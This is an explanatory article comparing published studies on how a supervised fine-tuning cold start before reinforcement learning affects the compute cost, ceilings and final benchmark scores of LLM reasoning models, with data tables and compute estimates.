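Developers often call a short SFT stage before RL a cold start. The best-known comparison is between DeepSeek's R1, which had a cold start, and R1-Zero, which did not. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL alone was slow and led to badly structured answers that mixed languages, and that the cold start fixed these problems and improved performance.

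Cleaner and more consistent answers are valuable, but they don't by themselves reduce the cost of RL. DeepSeek's published costs don't show how much compute the cold start saved.

R1-Zero's starting accuracy helps explain why RL worked without SFT. The base model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME before RL. If it had solved every training problem at that rate, 74% of groups of eight would have been useful. The true share was probably lower, because some problems are much harder than others, but the base model was well above the level at which nearly every group is wasted.

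Models that search the web can start much lower. They may need to make many searches before they answer, and a mistake at any point can keep them from getting the reward. They also have to write their searches in a format that the software can read. About half of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues skip the cold start. Developers of the others report that a cold start makes RL faster and more stable, partly because the model learns the formats quickly.

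In WebSailor, even the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, produced correct answers so rarely early in RL that it learned slowly. With a modest SFT cold start, the model reached a much higher final score than with RL alone. A large base model can therefore still need SFT if the task is far enough from what it can already do.

Yu and colleagues compared four Qwen models that answer questions about images. They drew about 50,000 SFT examples and 30,000 RL problems from the same source, and measured average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points DAPO added with and without SFT, and how far ahead the SFT-first models finished under each RL algorithm.

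| Starting model | Accuracy before training | Gain from DAPO alone | Gain from DAPO after SFT | Final lead with SFT first, DAPO | Final lead with SFT first, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 7.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 7.1 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

With DAPO, the benefit of SFT shrinks steadily as the starting model gets stronger, and disappears for the strongest. With GRPO, the strongest model also benefits least, but the decline isn't steady. Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of signal, since weak models produce mostly wrong answers and so give RL little to compare.

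The gains from DAPO fit that explanation for the weakest model, which gained less than a point from RL alone and 5 points from RL after SFT. The other three models gained less from RL after SFT than from RL alone. For them, SFT seems to have produced some of the improvement that RL would otherwise have produced, which could still save compute if SFT needed less of it than RL.

These are final scores, and the SFT-first models received more training in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much RL compute SFT saved. Reward on the training problems rose slightly more slowly after SFT, which weakly suggests that SFT slowed RL. But reward was a poor measure of progress. When Yu and colleagues trained the strongest model with GRPO, its accuracy on new problems eventually fell while its training reward kept rising, and SFT beforehand made this less severe. A comparison of RL speed should therefore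 use accuracy on problems outside the training set.

### Skills that the starting score does not show

Two models with the same score may learn at very different rates. Hu and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who identified four useful reasoning habits: checking one's work, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the desired result. Models that already had these habits improved a good deal through RL, while models without them gained little from the same training.

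This suggests that SFT could prepare a model for RL by teaching it the habits, even if its score barely changed at first. A model that backtracks can recover from some of its mistakes, and RL can then reinforce the recoveries. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which longer traces with frequent backtracking made RL more stable. Problems with more possible paths needed SFT examples with more backtracking.

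In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on which skills matter. They invented thousands of biographies so the model could not have seen the facts before. They asked questions that required it to combine facts it had memorized during training with facts supplied in the prompt. For example, a prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model would have to remember who the partner is and what that person does.

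The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. They trained one version on the two component skills separately, using about 88,000 examples that relied on memory and 2,700 that relied on the prompt. They trained the other on about 181,000 examples of the combined task. The combined-task version scored 90% on combinations of relations it had already seen, while the separate-skills version scored 35%. On questions with relations absent from the training questions, the separate-skills version was slightly ahead, at 24% to 18%.

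The version with separate skills improved far more during RL, even though the second version did better on the familiar questions. To rule out that it simply had more room to improve, Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only 10% or 20% of the combined examples, which gave them about the same starting score. They then trained every model with the same RL on 12,800 combined questions. The model with separate skills nearly doubled its score, while the others gained almost nothing.

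Both skills were necessary for a large gain. Models that had learned only one did not generalize well after RL, though they still gained more than models trained on the combined task. A fairly small SFT dataset of about 18,000 examples prepared the model well for RL when the examples covered the skills separately, but not when they combined them.

The formula for useful groups can't predict this difference from the average starting score alone. The models may have spread their successes differently across problems, or one model's successful answers may have contained steps that were more useful on other problems. The errors offer some support for the second explanation. Before RL, the model with separate skills usually failed early, when it had to use the facts in the prompt. After RL, it more often got through those steps and failed near the end, when it had to recall a memorized fact. RL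 seems to have taught it to combine the two skills.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. These models are small, and the task is artificial, with skills that are easier to separate than those in competition maths problems. Still, the experiment shows that the SFT examples closest to the final task can prepare a model poorly for RL, even when they produce the highest score before RL begins.

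### Tool calling, where RL alone was enough

Researchers at Nvidia and two universities found almost no benefit from a cold start when they trained models to call software tools. In this task, the model has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs, and a program compares the result with the correct call. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, divided the same 5,518 examples between SFT and RL in several ways:

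| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on half the examples | 81.50% |
| SFT on all the examples | 82.71% |
| RL on half the examples | 83.01% |
| SFT on one half, then RL on the other | 83.17% |
| RL on all the examples | 83.24% |

These SFT examples included reasoning traces from a stronger model. RL needed only the correct calls, so skipping SFT also avoided the cost of the traces.

However, Zhang and colleagues started "RL alone" from Qwen2.5 models that were already instruction-tuned, not from base models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored about 77% on the benchmark before any further training. At that success rate, most groups already contain both right and wrong answers unless the problems vary greatly in difficulty. The same RL method helped the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models much less, which fits the pattern in the image experiments.

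The experiment also compared runs that used the same number of examples but different amounts of compute. If GRPO generates eight rollouts per problem, each as long as a trace, and training makes one pass over the data, RL takes more than ten times as much compute per example as SFT. Splitting the examples between SFT and RL would then take about 55% as much compute as RL on all of them, for nearly the same accuracy. But RL on half the examples, with no SFT, would take only 50% and score 0.16 points less than the split. A developer would have to decide whether those 0.16 points were worth the extra compute and the cost of the traces.

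## Which examples to use in the supervised stage

A developer preparing SFT data must decide which problems to include, which model should write the solutions and which solutions to keep. Researchers have tested many ways to make these choices, but Yu and colleagues note in their survey of SFT for reasoning that most measure only scores after SFT. The dataset that produces the best scores at that stage may still prepare a model poorly for RL, as happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies.

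### Building a dataset

Developers start by collecting problems, or prompts, which costs almost nothing when someone else has published them. For *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with two public collections of problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions and kept only the mathematics problems.

The choice of prompts can matter more than anything the developer does to them afterwards. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. For each option, they generated 10,000 examples, fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on them, and averaged its scores on three benchmarks of programming and command-line work.

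| Decision | Options compared | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Worst of 95 sources; best source | 2.0; 18.8 |
| Whether to mix sources | Best source alone; four best sources | 16.7; 18.2 |
| Whether to rewrite the tasks | Unchanged; best rewriting method | 15.6; 15.3 |
| Which tasks to keep | Random choice; tasks that drew the longest answers from GPT-5 | 14.1; 17.4 |

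The source of the tasks made by far the largest difference. Choosing tasks that took GPT-5 longer to answer also helped, but rewriting the tasks did not. Training on the best single source gave a score of 18.8 in one comparison and 16.7 in another, so a gap of a point or two may be noise.

Each fine-tuning run took 160 GPU-hours, so testing the 95 sources alone took about 15,000. That is three times what DeepSeek used to create R1's SFT data, though on different chips. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset of 100,000 examples averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier model with open data averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. Other developers can now use the dataset without repeating the search. However, Raoof and colleagues ranked the options by their scores after SFT, and the order might change after RL.

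The developer then removes duplicates and any overlap with the benchmarks. Overlap makes SFT seem to save more RL than it does, because the model can recall solutions it has already seen. Ding and colleagues removed repeated prompts, then looked for overlap with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. They deleted the overlapping problems from the benchmarks instead of the training data, 669 of 2,826 test problems in all, including more than half of those from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Running an 8-billion-parameter embedding model over 889,000 short prompts takes only about 1 exaFLOP.

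Generating the traces takes much more compute. DeepSeek-R1 would need about 243 exaFLOPs to write 889,000 traces averaging 3,700 tokens. Using a stronger teacher may not help, since Raoof and colleagues found that the model with the best benchmark scores was not necessarily the best teacher. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes similar results for reasoning. Teachers that work steadily toward an answer can be more useful than stronger ones whose traces branch in many directions, and weak students may struggle to learn from long traces.

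A program can easily check final answers, but checking the steps in a trace requires another model or a person. In one study covered by the survey, choosing traces whose steps were relevant and followed from one another gave better results than checking answers alone. Another study found that some wrong steps may be worth keeping because they give the model practice in noticing and correcting mistakes.

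Finally, the developer balances difficulty and length. A common measure of difficulty is how often a model solves each problem. Ding and colleagues used four attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If each attempt is as long as an R1 trace, the four together take about a sixth of the compute of that trace. They called a problem easy if the model solved it every time and hard if it succeeded at most once. R1's solutions averaged 2,253 tokens for the easy problems and 8,532 for the hard ones. A developer who selects hard problems therefore also selects long traces, which take almost four times as much compute to generate and train on as the traces for easy problems.

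It isn't clear how long the traces should be. One study in the survey found that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that training only on short examples may raise the SFT score but often leads to a worse result after RL.

### The case for a thousand examples

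In early 2025, two projects suggested that a developer could do without most of this data. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 and Ye and colleagues' LIMO each used about a thousand carefully chosen examples, favoring hard and varied problems. Yu and colleagues cite them as evidence that so few examples are often enough to bring out a model's reasoning ability, and mention another study in which ten examples made a substantial difference.

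The usual explanation is that a model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to show it how to use that knowledge. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, connect this idea to a 2023 hypothesis about training models to follow instructions. They also cite later work that only partly supports the hypothesis, because models learned format and style from about 100 examples but kept improving at reasoning with more.

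Small datasets reduce the cost of both training and human checking. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for five passes over s1's thousand traces takes 2.9 exaFLOPs. At one minute per trace and $50 an hour, checking those traces by hand would cost about $830, compared with $38,000 for Limozin and colleagues' 46,000 traces. But if a small dataset leaves the model with less to gain from RL, that loss may outweigh the savings.

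### What a larger dataset adds

Ding and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They used s1's thousand traces, three sets of 102,000 (easy, hard and a random mix) and one set of 889,000. They saved checkpoints during each SFT run and started RL from them on a separate set of problems. They then split the final result into two parts:

ceiling = score after SFT + RL headroom

They estimated the ceiling by fitting Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve to each RL run, with the score after SFT as the starting point. The headroom is therefore how much RL could still add to a given checkpoint's score. Scores are average accuracy on the 2,157 remaining test problems.

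| SFT dataset | Best score after SFT | Highest ceiling | SFT exaFLOPs at highest ceiling | Average ceiling over all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 traces | 74.1% | 77.3% | 0.6 | 77% |
| Easy, 102,000 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 59 | 78% |
| Random mix, 102,000 | 75.7% | 79.7% | 104 | 78% |
| Hard, 102,000 | 76.9% | 82.8% | 268 | 80% |
| Large, 889,000 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 698 | 82% |

With RL alone, the model's score rose from 46.7% to about 71.5% within 25 exaFLOPs and then levelled off, with a fitted ceiling of 74.3%. SFT on the s1 traces raised it to 74.1% using 2.3 exaFLOPs and no RL. A developer satisfied with that score could therefore replace RL with SFT on a thousand good traces, using about a tenth of the compute.

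The s1 checkpoint with that score had only 2.5 points of headroom left. Checkpoints from the large dataset averaged 7.3 points, even though most of them also scored higher after SFT. Ding and colleagues later added sets of 220,000 and 440,000 traces, for which the highest ceilings were 82.6% and 82.8%, so 220,000 traces were enough for most of the benefit of scale. Scaling up the SFT data also improved results in Nvidia's AceReason project.

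A larger dataset doesn't require a longer SFT run. After 360 SFT steps, or about 35 exaFLOPs, one model had gone through the random mix of 102,000 traces 1.8 times, while another had seen about 184,000 traces from the large dataset once each. With nearly the same SFT compute, more variety gave a lower score before RL (69.2% versus 72.2%) but a higher estimated ceiling after it (82.5% versus 76.9%).

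### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

Ding and colleagues also measured the speed of RL by the compute it needed to make half its total gain. By this measure, more SFT did not consistently make RL faster, and RL from the base model was the fastest, at 1 exaFLOP. But the score at that halfway point differs between checkpoints. For the base model it is only about 60%, which every SFT checkpoint had passed before RL began.

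Their fitted curves can also be used to estimate the compute needed for the same score from different starting points. For the large dataset, this gives:

| SFT exaFLOPs | Score after SFT | RL exaFLOPs to reach 80% | Total to reach 80% | Total to reach 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 69.2% | 81 | 116 | about 1,060 |
| 175 | 74.1% | 27 | 202 | above the ceiling |
| 349 | 76.5% | 14 | 363 | 385 |
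| 698 | 77.3% | 13 | 711 | 726 |

The best amount of SFT depends on the score the developer wants. Increasing SFT from 35 to 698 exaFLOPs cuts the RL compute needed to reach a score of 80% by more than four-fifths, but makes total compute six times as large. For a score of 82%, the middle amount of SFT requires the least total compute, because RL from the earliest checkpoint slows down so much near its ceiling.

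By the same calculation, using the small dataset takes more compute overall. To reach 76%, a model trained on s1's traces would need about 120 exaFLOPs, nearly all of it for RL. A model trained on the large dataset would need about 96, of which 35 would go to SFT, 11 to RL, and about 50 to generating the 184,000 traces it was trained on.

Length may explain part of this. The s1 traces average 9,884 tokens, but Ding and colleagues cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens in RL and in testing. A model that had learned to write at that length would often have reached the limit before finishing, and its long rollouts would have increased the compute needed for each RL step. The small dataset might do better with a higher limit.

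These totals are rough because the ceilings and curves are estimates. Ding and colleagues fitted them to the first 71% of each run, on average, and the predictions for the rest were typically off by a little under a point. The estimated ceilings can be less stable. Three consecutive checkpoints from the hard dataset had ceilings of 77.8%, 82.8% and 80.3%, and it seems unlikely that the model's real potential rose and fell so sharply. The large dataset also had more chances of a high estimate because it had twelve checkpoints, while each smaller dataset had five. Even so, its lowest ceiling, 80.1%, was above every ceiling for s1, the easy set and the random mix.

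The RL setup also affected the results. In an earlier comparison, Ding and colleagues ran RL from a checkpoint with 1,048 exaFLOPs of SFT and reached 78.1%. They later estimated a ceiling of 83.1% for a checkpoint with the same amount of SFT, using different RL problems and a modified algorithm. Some of the gap between RL alone and the highest ceilings may therefore come from changes to RL. The test set is also weighted toward easy problems, with about 61% from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and only 2% from the AIME.

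### When to stop supervised training

Ding and colleagues recommend continuing SFT until the loss on held-out traces stops falling. They call training stable while this loss is within 2% of its minimum. Once the loss has risen 2% to 10% above the minimum, the model is mildly overfitting, or starting to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. Most datasets had their highest ceiling in the stable period, but the easy set had its highest during mild overfitting. When they trained on the easy set until the loss was more than 10% above its minimum, the ceiling fell quickly because RL could no longer add much.

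The evidence against stopping early is less clear. Ding and colleagues point out that switching to RL after 70 exaFLOPs of SFT on the large dataset gave a ceiling of 80.7%, compared with 84.0% after 698 exaFLOPs. But switching earlier, after 35 exaFLOPs, gave 82.5%. Either the ceiling doesn't rise steadily with SFT compute, or the estimates are too noisy to tell.

Their experiments with two other models avoid this problem because the models actually reached the reported scores, within 200 RL steps. Qwen2.5-14B reached 74.5% with RL alone. When it was first trained on 55,000 traces, it reached 78.8% if RL began after 33 exaFLOPs of SFT and 79.8% if RL began after 327. The first 33 exaFLOPs added more than 4 points to the final score, and the next 294 added one. Delaying RL made a bigger difference for the smaller Llama3.2-3B, trained on the large dataset. Its best result was 65.5% when RL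 began before the loss had settled and 70.4% when it began afterwards.

Llama3.2-3B also depended much more on the amount of data:

| SFT dataset | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% (base model) | 3.0% |
| s1, 1,000 traces | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| Easy, 102,000 | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| Hard, 102,000 | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| Large, 889,000 | 67.7% | 70.4% |

Nearly all the improvement came from SFT, and RL added less than 3 points in every case. Training on a thousand traces was enough to get Qwen2.5-7B past 74%, but a weaker model trained on the same number scored far lower. Very small datasets may therefore be enough only for models that learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

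The held-out loss could also help developers choose a dataset without trial RL runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, datasets with a lower minimum loss tended to have a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92). But this correlation rests on only a handful of datasets, and the larger ones usually had both the lower loss and the higher ceiling. The 199 held-out traces also came from the same collections as the larger datasets, which may put s1's traces at a disadvantage.

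### Hard examples and Meta's pruning

Ding and colleagues conclude that scale matters most and that harder traces raise the ceiling further when data is limited. But they compared sets with equal numbers of traces, and the hard traces were much longer, so training on them took more compute. With roughly equal SFT compute (89 to 104 exaFLOPs), the ceilings were 77.8% for the easy set, 78.1% for the hard set and 79.7% for the random mix. The hard set did better only with more than twice as much compute. Hard examples therefore seem most useful to a developer who has few problems to train on and enough compute for a long SFT run.

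Meta went much further in selecting for difficulty. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that SFT can over-constrain a model and limit its exploration during RL, which lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths. Meta therefore had other Llama models judge the difficulty of its SFT data and removed more than half of it as easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95% of the data. It then trained briefly on the rest before a large RL stage.

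This pruning would have saved a good deal of SFT compute on Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters for each token, about 40 times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. But Meta gives no results for the same model without the pruning. It also changed the RL stage by choosing harder prompts and repeatedly filtering out those that had become too easy. Meta credits this filtering with a better balance of compute and accuracy, so the contribution of the SFT data is unknown.

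Meta's experience doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefits of scale in mathematics. Llama 4 had to handle conversation and images as well as reasoning, so many of the deleted examples may have had little to do with reasoning. Ding and colleagues added more long mathematical traces, all from the same strong teacher. A developer could reasonably remove easy general examples and also add more varied reasoning traces.

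### Whether the reasoning has to be correct

Filtering for correct reasoning is worthwhile only if mistakes in the traces still affect the model after RL. To test this, Misra and colleagues sorted 601 wrong answers from a model into six kinds of error, such as faulty arithmetic, invented numbers and skipped steps. They then used a program to insert these errors into about 6,900 correct GSM8K solutions and carry each wrong number through to the end. They made 360 damaged datasets by varying the kind of error, its position, the share of damaged examples and whether the final answer was also wrong.

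They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters, on each dataset and then ran GRPO on the original problems with correct answers. The scores below are pass@2.

| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Damaged solutions only, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line traces with wrong sums | | 69.3% |

RL made up nearly all of the loss from poor SFT data. After SFT on the worst dataset, the model scored close to zero, 43.6 points behind, but after RL it was only 1.8 points behind. Scores after SFT had almost no correlation with scores after RL.

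The eight short traces did best of these options, even though their arithmetic is nonsense. One gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. But they follow the expected layout, with a question, a line of reasoning and an answer after a marker. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer and that the model then finds the reasoning during RL. They suggest that the full set of solutions did worse because it tied the model more closely to particular ways of solving the problems.

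Misra and colleagues estimate that SFT took 1.92 GPU-hours on the full GSM8K data and less than 0.01 on the eight short traces, while each RL run took 2.85. Using the traces instead of the full dataset therefore cut total compute by about 40% and raised the score. However, all the models had the same long RL stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether correct solutions would have helped RL reach a given score sooner.

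The conditions favored RL because OLMo-2-1B could already solve 22% of the problems in a single attempt. If every problem were equally hard for it, 86% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. The scoring program accepted only answers in the exact format, which may explain part of the low score for RL alone. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by RL alone solved 80.1%.

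In experiments by Ding and colleagues, Llama3.2-3B had no such head start and reached only 25% after training on a thousand correct traces followed by RL. The models, problems and traces all differed, so the two results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that learning the format is enough only when the model can already solve a fair share of the RL problems. In the RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, Lambert also rejects the idea that SFT is for formatting and RL for reasoning. He describes SFT as a very compute-efficient foundation and says RL then teaches the model much more on harder problems.

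## Whether a stronger supervised model stays ahead after reinforcement learning

Developers often pick an SFT dataset or checkpoint by its benchmark score before RL. That works only if the ranking stays the same after RL, and two large studies from 2025 had conflicting results on this. Researchers at Nvidia found that stronger SFT models stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin. Researchers at Meta found many cases in which the better SFT model ended up worse, and they proposed other ways to predict performance after RL.

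### Nvidia's comparison

Liu, Yang and colleagues (*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of seven SFT datasets, numbered v1 to v7. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces. The smallest dataset had 36,000 examples, half in maths and half in code, and the largest had 2.2 million. SFT scores rose with dataset size. New problems seemed to help more than extra solutions to existing ones, although seven datasets are too few to separate the two effects precisely.

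The v5 and v7 models then went through RL in stages that raised the limit on answer length from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. On the 2024 AIME, v7's lead over v5 fell from 6.6 points before RL to 1.6 after RL on maths problems.

A second comparison covers more benchmarks. Nvidia had earlier applied the same RL recipe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on R1's answers. HMMT and BRUMO are university-run maths contests, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last two columns are in percentage points.

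| Benchmark | DeepSeek's SFT model, before and after RL | Nvidia's SFT model, before and after RL | Nvidia's lead before RL | Nvidia's lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5%, 69.0% | 62.0%, 72.6% | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6%, 51.8% | 48.8%, 57.2% | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1%, 44.1% | 43.8%, 52.1% | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 51.2%, 62.2% | 59.4%, 69.8% | 8.2 | 7.6 |
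| AIME 2025 | 39.0%, 53.6% | 48.4%, 64.8% | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.3%, 33.9% | 31.1%, 42.9% | 4.8 | 9.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the stronger supervised model's lead roughly halved on the two older tests but shrank only slightly or grew on the four with newer problems. Liu and colleagues point out that AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6 are less likely to overlap with the training data. The narrowing on the older tests may therefore be weaker evidence about reasoning ability than it seems.

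The result also depends on how well RL is run, including the choice of temperature. When a model generates rollouts, the software divides its raw token scores by the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. Liu and colleagues trained the same SFT model at three temperatures. By the end of the 16,000-token stage, its AIME 2025 score had risen from 48.4% to 52.4% at a temperature of 0.6, to 56.8% at 0.85 and to 56.7% at 1.0. A temperature of 0.85 also gave the best scores on the other three benchmarks they checked. They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps entropy, measured after dividing the scores by the temperature, at around 0.3.

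SFT changes a model's entropy, so the best sampling temperature can differ between checkpoints. An experiment that uses one temperature for all of them could make a good starting model look bad.

### What catching up costs

Both models went through the same RL recipe, so the weaker model's larger gains on some tests don't mean that its RL used less compute. A better way to compare training costs is to measure how much RL the stronger model needed to match the weaker model's final scores. After only the first two maths stages, the stronger model scored 56.8% on AIME 2025, 52.1% on LiveCodeBench v5 and 47.1% on v6, compared with 53.6%, 51.8% and 44.1% for the weaker model after the whole recipe. The stronger model was still behind only on AIME 2024, with 67.6% against 69.0%. A developer content with the weaker model's scores could have skipped most of the later stages, which have the most expensive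 steps because they allow the longest answers.

The better data also took compute, probably a lot. The v7 dataset has nearly twice as many solutions per problem as v6, which was larger than v5, so v7 has roughly a million more examples than v5. If the traces average 6,000 tokens and the model makes five passes over them, which is about when Liu and colleagues saw scores level off, the FLOP rules used earlier give about 1,260 exaFLOPs of SFT for the extra million examples, plus about 440 for R1 to write them. An RL step with 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens takes 0.57 exaFLOPs, so the extra data would have to save about 3,000 such steps to offset the compute it took.

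For comparison, Liu and colleagues tried between 1,200 and 2,300 steps for the first RL stage, which had much shorter answers. The later stages may have been long enough to allow a saving of that size, but RL would have to be shortened by most of its length. At this scale, the higher final score is a stronger argument for more SFT data than the possible saving in RL. Other developers need a smaller saving because Nvidia has released the dataset, but they would still have to save about 2,200 steps to make up for the compute used in SFT.

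### Meta's counterexamples

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base with SFT and GRPO, using more than a million GPU-hours. They averaged scores over seven maths benchmarks.

In one set of Llama experiments, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. Models with better SFT scores usually ended up better, but enough variation remained unexplained that choosing between two checkpoints by SFT score was risky.

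Some kinds of SFT, such as training repeatedly on the same examples, raised the score before RL much more than the score after it. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, Llama models trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower after SFT than models trained on repeated examples, but almost 6 points higher after RL.

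With the same SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, Ding and colleagues estimated a higher ceiling with the larger, less repeated dataset.

Short examples also raised the model's SFT score quickly, because they resemble what it would have written anyway, but they prepared it less well for RL. This matters for cost because short traces are the cheapest to generate and train on.

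Qwen3-4B was the most extreme case. SFT raised its score a good deal, but in most cases its final score after RL was no better than with RL alone, and was sometimes worse. In those cases, the money spent on SFT would have been wasted. However, SFT on the longest examples improved the final score, and a mix of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest gave the best Qwen3 result in the study.

### Two better predictors

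Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that a developer could make before starting RL. One is the loss on SFT examples held out of training. As the model repeats its training data, this loss eventually starts to rise even while benchmark scores are still improving, and the rise is associated with smaller gains from RL. Ding and colleagues use a similar loss to decide when to stop SFT.

The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. Kang and colleagues reason that GRPO mostly turns pass@k into pass@1, by teaching the model to reliably find solutions that it used to find only occasionally. In Nvidia's experiments, RL also raised pass@128, by about 5 points on LiveCodeBench v6, so pass@64 isn't a strict limit on what RL can achieve.

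Drawing only 64 answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Kang and colleagues drew 256 and used a standard formula. If c of n answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. The evaluator calculates this for each problem and averages the results.

Suppose two checkpoints each write ten answers to two problems. Checkpoint A solves the first problem all ten times and never solves the second, so its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 50%. Checkpoint B solves the first problem four times and the second twice, so its pass@1 is 30%. Its pass@4 is 1 − 15/210, or 93%, on the first problem and 1 − 70/210, or 67%, on the second, for an average of 80%. If B's true success rates are 40% and 20%, about 91% of its groups of eight answers would be useful for RL, whereas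 almost none of A's would be.

Kang and colleagues compared how closely each measurement's ranking of SFT models matched the ranking by final score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What varied between SFT models | Model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
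| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | | 0.98 |

The blanks are there because held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples. A model trained on short traces will predict long ones badly, even if it would perform well after RL.

The correlations are high, but each is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, because Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each model. The 0.98 figure is an average over three groups totaling about a dozen models. Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores. For the Mistral models that differed in the number of examples and passes, pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation in the final score, compared with 79% for held-out loss. Kang and colleagues also measured pass@64 and the final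 score on the same benchmarks. Using separate problems to choose a checkpoint would keep a developer from overestimating the final score.

### How much RL the predictors save

Each of Kang and colleagues' RL runs took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. A developer with five SFT checkpoints could run RL from all of them, for up to 4,800 GPU-hours, and keep the best result. If the developer could predict well which checkpoint would perform best after RL, one run would be enough.

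Measuring pass@64 also takes compute. For 500 problems with 256 answers each, the model has to generate 128,000 answers. Kang and colleagues used 2,048 rollouts per RL step, and generation accounts for a quarter of the compute in each step. If the answers are as long as the rollouts, measuring one checkpoint takes as much compute as about 16 RL steps, and measuring five takes as much as about 80. Skipping four RL runs of 500 steps each saves 2,000 steps. Generation uses chips inefficiently, so the measurement takes a larger share of chip time than of compute, but even if generation took up all the time in RL, measuring five checkpoints would take only as long as about 310 steps.

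This saves compute by avoiding failed or unnecessary runs. It doesn't shorten the remaining run, and a developer who would only have tried one checkpoint saves nothing, though the final model may be better. Measuring held-out loss takes even less compute, since the model only has to read existing traces. Kang and colleagues suggest first using it to discard checkpoints with both a low score and a high loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

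### Tests of the predictors in 2026

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed pass@k during SFT and measured the effect after RL. Their version of SFT skipped the examples on which the model had already improved most, which usually raised pass@16. They trained OLMo-3 7B with this method and with ordinary SFT on three coding datasets, then ran the same GRPO procedure on the resulting models, using problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

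| SFT data and method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode, skipping | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, ordinary | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Magicoder, skipping | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, ordinary | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, skipping | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

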